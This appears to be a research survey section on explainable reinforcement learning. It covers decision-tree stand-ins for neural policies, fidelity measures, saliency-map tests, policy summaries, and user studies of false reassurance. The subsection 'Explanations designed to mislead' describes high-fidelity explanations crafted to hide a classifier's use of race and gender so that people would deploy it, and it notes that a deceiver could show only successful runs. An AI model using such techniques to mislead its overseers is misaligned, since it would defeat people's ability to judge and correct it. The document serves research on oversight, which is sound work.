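### What an agent can do and what it will do

A model of what an agent can do doesn't settle what it will choose to do. The methods differ in how far they involve the agent's own choices:

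| Method | Who chooses the actions | What the model describes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent interrogation | the questioner | what each action does |
| QACE | the questioner | how often each outcome follows |
| Capability discovery | the agent, towards a state the questioner sets | what the agent achieves when asked |
| ATLAS | the agent | what the agent did in its recorded runs |

In the first two methods, the agent only has to follow instructions. A learned policy like the delivery robot's doesn't accept instructions, so the researcher would have to run the actions without the policy. The model would then describe the robot's body and the building. If the corridor door is now open, the locked-door robot would get the same model as a robot that had tried both routes.

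Capability discovery does use the agent's own policy, which causes a different problem. Verma and colleagues found that agents with fixed policies needed more questions than agents that searched for a route, because many of the requested states were not on the policy's usual path. They wrote these policies by hand, so nobody has yet shown how the method works with learned ones. If the delivery robot always takes the ramp, it will fail to reach a state halfway down the corridor, and the program may record this as something the robot can't do. The method's theorem guarantees only that some sequence of actions reaches each state in the model, and a fixed policy's failure to reach a state doesn't show that no such sequence exists.

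If an agent refuses some instructions, the program questioning it will record those refusals as inability. For example, if a delivery agent can load fragile boxes but declines to, the program will record "box not fragile" as a precondition of loading.

DAAISy makes the opposite mistake when the robot's habits change but its abilities don't. Suppose that after an update the robot starts taking the corridor. The old model contains a shorter route by the ramp, so DAAISy tests whether the robot can still climb. The robot succeeds, and DAAISy correctly finds that nothing about climbing has changed. But the user would still want to know that the robot now takes a different route.

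Predicting behaviour from a capability model requires assuming how the agent chooses, for instance that it takes the route with the highest return. Researchers can test that assumption by changing the simulator. If they made slips on the ramp as frequent and as serious as the observer believes, QACE would find the new probability, and a planner using the recovered model would switch to the corridor. A fixed policy trained only on a dry ramp would probably keep climbing, whether or not it had ever tried the corridor. The mismatch would show that the capability model can't predict this robot's choices. To find out whether the locked door caused the habit, the researchers would still have to retrain the robot with the door open.

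## Simple stand-in models and whether they match the policy

A stand-in model, unlike a capability model, predicts what a robot will choose to do. It is a simple policy, such as a decision tree, that researchers train to give the same actions as a complex one. Some stand-ins are tiny. In cart-pole, a standard test task, a cart has to keep a pole upright by pushing left or right. *ReShap* (2026) prints a stand-in for a trained cart-pole network that an earlier method, SILVER, reduced to one formula:

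f = −0.193x − 0.523v − θ − ω + 0.0014

Here x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and speed of rotation. The sign of f gives the direction of the push, so a reader can work out the next move with a calculator.

Engineers can deploy the simple policy in place of the network, or keep the network in control and use the simple policy to explain it. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes agents that are explainable by construction from explanations produced afterwards. Zhang and colleagues use language models to describe an agent's behaviour from a decision tree, and the tree serves only as an explanation. A deployed tree may perform worse than the network, but anyone who reads it learns what the agent will do. If the network stays in control, the tree misdescribes the agent wherever the two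 policies differ.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

Transferring a network's behaviour to a simpler policy is known as policy distillation. The obvious way is to record the network's runs and fit a tree to its actions. But one wrong action can take the tree into a state that the network never reached, where the tree has no examples to follow. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore collects states by running the tree itself:

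1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Draw a training set from the record, favouring states where a wrong action would lose the most return.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Run the tree, label each state it visits with the action the network would have taken there, and add these examples to the record.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, and keep the tree that does best in a final test.

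The weight of a state in step 2 is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the return the network predicts from the state minus the return it predicts after the worst action there. Suppose a wrong turn at the fork lowers the delivery robot's return by 2, because it can turn round after one step and still take the ramp, while a wrong move beside a staircase would lower it by 40. If both states are equally common in the record, VIPER draws the staircase state 20 times as often. A small tree can make only a few distinctions, and the weighting favors the states where mistakes lower the return most.

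In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly. DAgger, the earlier method it builds on, needed 7,967 nodes. DAgger also runs the tree to collect training states, but it counts every mistake equally. When a network outputs only action probabilities and no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead. This reflects how serious a mistake is only if the network gives higher probabilities to actions with higher returns.

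Bastani and colleagues also distilled a network for a simplified Pong into a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. They then used a solver to check every allowed starting position and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have expected a failure that doesn't happen. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one node, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. That proof is useful if the tree itself will play the game, but it guarantees nothing about the network.

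### Measuring fidelity

Researchers use "fidelity" for several different quantities:

- Action agreement is the share of states in which the stand-in and the network choose the same action.
- Return agreement is the stand-in's average return divided by the network's.
- Agreement on chosen states is action agreement counted only where a mistake would matter, such as near a collision.

Suppose the delivery robot's network always takes the ramp and a tree takes the corridor. One step into the corridor, the network would still turn back, because the door is 5 steps away by the ramp and 6 by the corridor. Further in, it would continue down the corridor, so the tree agrees with the network on 5 of the corridor's 7 steps, or 71%. The tree's return is 13, which is 81% of the network's 16. But the two disagree at the fork, which is the choice the observer asked about.

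Bastani and colleagues proved that the return a stand-in loses is the sum of what each of its actions would lose if the network took over straight afterwards. Here the wrong turn loses 2 and carrying on loses 1, which adds up to the missing 3. A count of disagreements leaves out these amounts. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a line of squares. The best policy goes left and turns off just before the end to collect the top reward. The right-hand end has a slightly smaller reward. The first two rows of the table show the results when the line is long enough for 50 decisions each way. The last two come from *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which distilled networks for two Atari games.

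| Stand-in | Same action as the original policy | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 98% | 0 out of 150 |
| Always go right | 2% | over 149 out of 150 |
| Logistic regression, Ms. Pac-Man | 82.9% | noticeably below the network |
| Decision tree, Road Runner | 54.7% | slightly above the network |

The Road Runner tree might be a good replacement for its network, but it would describe the network poorly because it mispredicts almost half of the network's actions.

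A high agreement score can hide important differences between a stand-in and the network. If disagreements are independent, a stand-in with 98% action agreement has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of matching the network throughout a 100-step run. But disagreements may be concentrated in certain states. For example, if 2% of states are emergencies, a decision tree could disagree with the network in every emergency and still score 98%.

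The agreement score also depends on which states are tested. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured agreement on a regular grid of states. In cart-pole, the grid covered pole angles up to 12 degrees, but every run starts with the pole almost upright and a good controller keeps it there. For some of the trees, agreement on the grid had no obvious connection with performance, probably because many grid states rarely occur. The grid is still the better test for predicting how the cart will respond to a shove.

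Two policies can earn the same return but behave visibly differently, so comparing returns alone can miss the difference. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a cart-pole network that holds the pole nearly still with smooth forces. The tree distilled from it also keeps the pole up, but it switches rapidly between a few fixed forces, which makes the pole rock between two angles.

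### Where the disagreements fall

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They distilled the policies of simulated drones into decision trees. The drones exchange messages while searching a grid for targets together. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of held-out states, and at that rate the two would disagree about four times per drone over a full run of 200 steps.

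Farooq and Iqbal wanted to check the trees for collisions and apply the result to the networks. Their theorem assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement causes a crash, so it adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the trees' collision probability. The resulting bound is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore ran the networks 10,000 times. The networks collided in 0.2% of runs, against 0.3% in the model built from the trees, so the safety result carried over. The match was looser for the task, with the networks catching every target in 48.2% of runs while the trees' model predicted 43.8%.

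Farooq and Iqbal explain the difference by where the disagreements occurred. About 68% were in crowded areas and only 7% were close to another drone. But the 7% is a share of the disagreements, not the rate at which the trees disagree with the policy when another drone is close. If such states make up 1% of all states, that rate is about 15%, and if they make up 10%, it is about 1.5%. The simulated runs are the stronger evidence, but they all began with drones scattered at random, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that other starting positions could give different results.

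Fidelity can also vary between parts of one explanation. *xSRL* (2024) explains agents that estimate both how well an action serves the task and how risky it is. For one agent, the explanation's error was 25.6% on task value and 62.8% on risk. Averaging the two would have hidden the larger error on risk, which matters most for safety.

### Matching actions for the wrong reason

Perfect agreement on visited states doesn't guarantee that the tree and the network respond to the same things. Suppose the delivery robot's network takes the ramp whenever the lobby lights are on, and the lights go on at six every evening. A tree that splits on "after six o'clock" matches every recorded action, but it predicts the wrong action if someone switches on the lights at noon. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball pose the same problem, because the heights of the paddle and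 the ball were almost perfectly correlated. A tree that split on the ball's height could have matched the agents' moves while giving the wrong explanation for them.

A stand-in that matches the network under training conditions may therefore not match it elsewhere, sometimes because the stand-in performs better. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that imitate a network driving a simulated racing car. The programs transferred more easily than the network to conditions that neither had been trained on. This is a reason to use a program as the driver, but it also means that the program stops describing the network under new conditions, when people are most likely to want an explanation.

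### Testing saliency maps by intervention

A saliency map doesn't imitate the policy, so it produces no actions to compare with the policy's. People look at the highlighted parts of the screen and infer what the agent is doing, and researchers can test that inference. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three were supported by further experiments.

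Atrey and colleagues then tested three stories of this kind in versions of Atari games that let them move objects and change the score:

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The map lights up around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. When the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the highlighting did not move with it reliably. It grew weaker on one side of the screen and stronger on the other.
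- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score is often highlighted as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it or made it count down. The agent's results got worse by different amounts, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The correlation between the two changes was between 0.04 and 0.27.
- Enemies in Amidar seem to light up when they come close, as if the agent were watching for them. For one of the five enemies, distance and highlighting did have a correlation of −0.28 in recorded play. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.03.

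The maps may still have highlighted the right pixels in these tests. Changing the score harmed the Amidar agent, which is consistent with the map. But the map couldn't show whether the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route or in some other way. The Breakout result is compatible with an agent that aims at tunnels only where they usually appeared in training. Atrey and colleagues tested agents from one training algorithm on two games, and recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

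Later work uses such interventions to compute standard scores. The usual test, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. *XRL-Bench* (2024) also perturbs the unimportant features. A large fall is hard to interpret because the altered input may simply be unfamiliar to the network. The same problem arose when researchers hid the opponent from the Pong agents.

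Explanations written by language models need another kind of test, because they can be plausible without depending on the agent. For example, "It took the ramp because the ramp is shorter" is a sensible guess about any delivery robot, but it is false of the locked-door robot. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about a particular agent in an open-world game that can't be answered from general knowledge of the game.

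### The argument for deploying the simple policy

If an explanation of a network may be wrong in unknown places, it may be better not to use the network. The argument has five premises:

1. A stand-in that is simpler than the network differs from it somewhere.
2. A user who sees only the stand-in can't tell where.
3. A simple policy that acts by itself has no such gap, because it is its own description.
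4. For the task in question, some simple policy performs about as well as the network.
5. People can read that policy.

Engineers should therefore deploy the simple policy. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) add that engineers should train it directly, since converting a trained network into a tree loses information. Their method, SYMPOL, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn trees that average 50 nodes.

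A simple stand-in can sometimes match a complicated network exactly, because the network may have learned something simple. In the deterministic grid world in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021), a tree stand-in reproduced the original policy exactly, though the match got worse as randomness increased. A passer-by can't tell where the two differ, but an engineer can run the tree alongside the network and raise an alert whenever they choose different actions.

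Most of the dispute is about performance. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) produced about 40,000 small policies from trained networks. The small policies almost always matched the networks on classic control tasks such as cart-pole. They fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games, though results varied widely between tasks. Some readable policies solved Pong, where the state has 20 numbers, and a running robot task, where it has 17, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, where it has 180. No type of policy was best on every task. The largest trees had only 128 nodes, so the study doesn't show how much of the networks' performance a bigger tree would recover. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the running robot had 9,757 nodes and reached 96% of the network's return.

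Language models have since changed how people obtain simple policies. *Code to Control* (2026) had a language model write game-playing programs and improve them from experience. The programs beat PPO, a standard model-free algorithm trained for 100,000 steps, on all six Atari games tested. That is very little training for an Atari agent; Atrey and colleagues trained theirs for 40 million steps. With much more training, PPO caught up on some games, but the programs stayed ahead on half of the six.

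*AutoHarness* (2026) compared programs with a stronger player, the language model GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, on 16 single-player text games. The programs won three, lost five and tied eight, and cost almost nothing to run. Newer language models play better than GPT-5.2, but they presumably write better programs too. For games of this size the gap is now small, and often absent. Neither comparison is much evidence about tasks that start from raw camera images or involve a thinking opponent. *DiPRL* (2026) also notes that if the best strategy needs a loop and the programming language has none, training may settle on a readable program that plays worse.

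Using a simple stand-in model assumes that people can read it. A person can trace a single decision through a tree of 9,757 nodes but can't keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER's deeper trees. Kohler and colleagues measured readability by a program's size and running time, without human readers, and found that policies rank differently on the two measures. Judged by size, a small network can be easier to read than a tree.

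In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify a decision-tree policy by pruning it, accepting each cut only if a statistical test finds that the return is not appreciably worse. This is the right criterion when the tree itself is the policy. If the tree is meant to explain a neural network, the test would have to compare the tree's actions with the network's, because a cut can leave the return unchanged and still make the tree a less accurate explanation.

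Large trees are also faster to check for robustness than neural networks, which is useful even if nobody reads the trees. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a Pong state could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states, and had not finished after an hour on the fifth.

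Even a short, readable policy gives observers only part of what they want to know. Someone who reads the rule "at the fork, take the ramp" knows what the delivery robot will do but may still expect it to slip.

### When a rough explanation is useful

A low-fidelity explanation can be valuable if its suggestions are tested separately. *ORCAID* (2026) approximates a network with a small set of rules and uses them to look for faults. It mirrors a rule, so that what the agent does on one side becomes a proposed action for the other, and overrides the network with the mirrored rule. If the return rises, the network has a weakness there. The rules can be quite inaccurate because the test runs on the real policy. Saliency maps can be used the same way when researchers follow them with interventions.

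Without such a test, a rough explanation is good enough if mistakes do little harm and the user knows roughly when to expect them. Suppose a sign in the building reads "this robot uses the ramp" and is right on 90% of runs. The observer had given the ramp a 12% chance, so the sign greatly improves their guess about the robot's route, and stepping aside unnecessarily does them little harm. A porter who leaves boxes in the corridor because of the sign also needs to know when it is wrong, since the other 10% of runs may be the evenings when the robot carries its heaviest loads and the boxes are dangerous.

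## How explanations can reassure people wrongly

An explanation can do harm even if it matches the policy exactly. Suppose the delivery robot never slips on a dry ramp but usually slips on a wet one. A visitor watches ten clips of it climbing on dry days, then lets it carry a box of glassware up the ramp on a rainy afternoon. Every clip was accurate, but together they caused false reassurance, which happens when an explanation raises a person's reliance on a policy in a situation where the policy isn't reliable. Reliance here means what people do, such as letting the robot go ahead, not what they say about it.

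An unfaithful explanation does not always reassure people wrongly, because false reassurance, unlike fidelity, depends on what the listener does next. Suppose someone tells the visitor that the locked-door robot takes the ramp because it tried both routes and found the ramp quicker. This is false, because the robot has never been down the corridor. But if the visitor concludes only that they can leave the robot alone on a dry ramp, they are relying on it where it works.

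The clips can cause an accident only if they leave out the wet ramp, the visitor assumes the robot copes there too, and the visitor acts on that assumption. Different experiments cover different steps.

### What a summary leaves out

Nobody can watch a policy in every state, so someone or something has to choose what to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, let a program choose by scoring the importance of each state:

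I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance with essentially the same weight that VIPER gives to states when it trains a decision tree. It runs the agent 50 times and keeps clips of the five most important moments. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, which makes the clips more varied.

Amir and Amir summarised the play of three Pac-Man agents with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. Comparing the weakest agent with the strongest should have been easiest, but the opening clips were especially misleading there,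 apparently because the strongest agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further with the hardest comparison.

People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, they judged the two stronger agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary leaves out, so they may think it is enough.

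The summary also depends on the agent's own Q-values, and a poorly trained agent may not recognise which states matter. If the delivery robot's network predicts the same return for a wet ramp as for a dry one, nothing in the Q-values would lead the program to include the wet one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in the selected states. For teams, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately may misrepresent what the agents do together.

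Random clips don't depend on Q-values, but they can miss failures by chance. If a robot slips on one climb in ten, ten random clips of its climbs will show no slip about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

### How viewers fill the gaps

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people extrapolate from a summary in different ways in different contexts. A viewer might expect the agent to repeat what it did in a similar state, or infer its goals and use them to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked people to explain their predictions of a robot's path. Most reasoned about the robot's rewards and costs, and those people generally made the best predictions.

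In Narayan's tasks the robot always acted optimally for its reward, so this reasoning was sound. It is riskier with a learned policy. Someone who infers that the locked-door robot wants to avoid slipping may wrongly expect it to stay off a wet ramp.

People also infer goals that the agent doesn't have. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who had been shown videos of agents learning. One view in the interviews was that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

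*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that accurate clips can mislead. The agent in the study had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid and usually failed when it started in another. People watched ten clips, then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room with three possible continuations. One showed what the agent actually did, one came from a policy that always succeeded there, and one showed a different kind of failure.

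Frost and colleagues' own method uses counterfactual trajectories: it pauses the agent during a run, has a second policy steer it somewhere unusual, and then lets the agent continue from there. The other two groups saw only runs from the familiar room, chosen either at random or to include states where the agent strongly preferred one action.

| Clips | Chose the real continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
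|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Strong preferences | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would score 33% on the first task, so the two groups that saw only familiar situations did much worse than chance. The group that saw counterfactual clips avoided this error but learned almost nothing, since it scored 36%, barely above chance. Each group had only ten people.

The last column comes from a separate task with more people, and its differences are not significant. Each of the two agents in that task succeeded from only one of the four rooms. If the rooms came up equally often, always predicting failure would have scored 75%, more than any group did. This fits Frost and colleagues' informal observation that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

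Observers can also trust an agent too little. On average, the people in the 2025 video study rated the agents' progress in line with the real learning curves. But *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reanalysed their written responses and found that some observers mistook exploration for randomness or thought a failing agent had learned nothing.

Their proposed remedy is a signal that rises when the agent learns something, calculated as the average size of the agent's last five errors in predicting its return. No one has tested it on people, and it could cause false reassurance of its own. Suppose a ramp causes a slip half the time, with a penalty of 10. Once the robot has learned this, it expects an average penalty of 5, so its prediction is still off by 5 on every climb. The signal would stay high, and a teacher who took it for progress would wait for an improvement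 that can't come.

If viewers extrapolate wrongly, showing them typical mistakes might help. Narayan taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots. During practice, one group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained their predictions, and a third had to explain and correct a wrong path based on earlier participants' common errors. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. In a second test a day or so later, the two groups that wrote explanations had improved slightly, while the group that only predicted paths had got worse. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers), and only 30 people took the second test.

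### Deciding when to take control

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people when they would take control from a policy. They define a critical state as one where the best action is worth much more than the average action. The HIGHLIGHTS score instead compares the best action with the worst. If nine of ten possible actions are worth 16 and one is worth −24, the HIGHLIGHTS score is 40 and Huang and colleagues' is 4. If only one is worth 16 and nine are worth −24, the HIGHLIGHTS score is still 40, but theirs is 36.

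In their first study, 72 people judged a policy for the game Pong. Some saw a correct set of critical states, others saw a set with a deliberate flaw, and a final group heard only that the policy won 95% of the time. People trusted the policy significantly less when a critical state showed it making a wrong move. Leaving a critical state out did not lower their stated trust, and the evidence that it made them take control more often was weak (p = 0.11). This suggests people notice a mistake much more readily than an omission.

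The second study used two learned policies for driving on a simulated motorway. They crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people each saw both policies through either ten critical states, a one-minute recording (a rollout), or random states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations.

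People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Those who had seen recordings or random states showed no significant difference. When rating the policies, people who saw critical states favoured the better one on all five questions. Those who saw recordings did so less consistently, and those who saw random states rated the two about the same. But these differences between the groups' ratings were not statistically significant.

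Critical states also made people less inclined to take control from either policy, compared with the other groups. For the worse policy, this means more reliance on a car that fails in at least two of the situations. The published tests pool the seven situations that matter, so they don't show whether reliance also rose in those two. Critical states clearly helped people tell the policies apart, but they may also have given them some false reassurance.

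### Judging whether an update helped

A policy that people already trust can get worse when it changes. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed whichever ready-made policy best matched the corrections. Some people saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, others on a random board, and others on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group got each update automatically, without a demonstration.

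In the control group, updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards in 65% of cases, so assuming improvement is often correct. But when an update made the policy worse, people who saw the familiar board chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, although the researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm. People who saw the contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The familiar board was more helpful than the contrasting one only for judging performance on the familiar board itself.

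Participants chose a harmful update 58% of the time after seeing an accurate demonstration on the familiar board. This is misplaced reliance, but the study doesn't show how much the demonstration contributed to it, because the control group wasn't asked to choose.

Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, with a bonus that depended on the score. In the contrasting-board group, those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves. There was no significant difference in the other two groups. All three groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

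The method needs the user's reward to find the board with the largest difference in score, but a system that has the reward could simply report which policy is better. Showing only one contrasting board can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 1 point on 17 of 18 boards and loses 10 points on the other. It is better by 0.39 points on average, but the demonstration would show only the loss.

### Explanations designed to mislead

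Unlike the researchers in these studies, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately deceived their participants in *How do I fool you?*. They used a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, rather than a policy. It labelled defendants as risky or not risky to release on bail. They asked 47 law students which facts such a program should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most wanted it to use previous time in jail and missed court dates.

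Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but not the other two. They also built three explanations, each a set of simple rules that closely imitated the classifier. Participants saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would deploy it |
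|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten viewers, so 9.1% is probably one person in 11, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The gap appeared even though the researchers had warned every viewer that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

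The deception works because other facts about a defendant can reveal race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead people if an acceptable fact always matches a forbidden one, as with the tree that split on the time of day instead of the lobby lights.

Letting people ask questions about the classifier helped. Six other participants could explore it from several angles, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

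No published experiment appears to have repeated this with reinforcement learning policies. Deception might be easier there, because the deceiver could show only the robot's successful runs instead of writing a misleading rule. The bail study also tested something slightly different from false reassurance as defined here, because participants objected to the classifier's reasons and the study did not ask them to spot cases where it would be wrong.

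### What a user study has to measure

Many studies ask people how they feel about an explanation. *CausalXRL* (2026) measures trust by agreement with statements such as "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves", but someone wrongly reassured by the explanation would agree too. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) lists higher trust as an expected benefit of its explanations, but it is a benefit only if the agent deserves that trust. Raters in the sleet study liked the explicable car best, but this doesn't show that they knew when it would fail.

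*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to identify an agent's goal. Their confidence was only weakly correlated with their accuracy, and most of their ratings of the explanations were not correlated with their accuracy at all. People's ratings may partly reflect whether they agree with an explanation. In Narayan's pilot, participants often found a test more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. People can also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

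To detect false reassurance, a study has to test whether people can predict when the policy will fail and whether they hand control to it in those situations. It needs a comparison group that gets no explanation. It also needs both situations where the policy succeeds and situations where it fails, because an explanation that made people refuse all help would also prevent false reassurance.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), one group of participants switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them tell the difference. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that giving arguments both for and against a language model's answer made people less likely to accept a wrong one.

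| Study | Did people predict the policy's behaviour? | Did people decide whether to rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | no | yes, in hypothetical takeovers |
| Amir and Amir | no | yes, by choosing an agent for a bonus |
| Solomon and colleagues | no, they judged which policy was better | yes, by handing over a round for a bonus |
| Frost and colleagues | yes, including failures | no |
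| Lakkaraju and Bastani | no | yes, in a hypothetical deployment |
| Narayan | yes, but the robot never failed | no |

The two papers on observers of learning agents measured neither how well people predict failures nor how much they rely on the policy. None of the studies in the table tested both in the same people, so none can show whether people who rely on a failing policy do so because they expect it to succeed.

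Researchers also have to include failures in their tests on purpose. If a robot fails in one situation in a hundred, a test of ten random situations will contain no failures about 90% of the time, and an explanation that revealed none of the robot's weaknesses would pass it.
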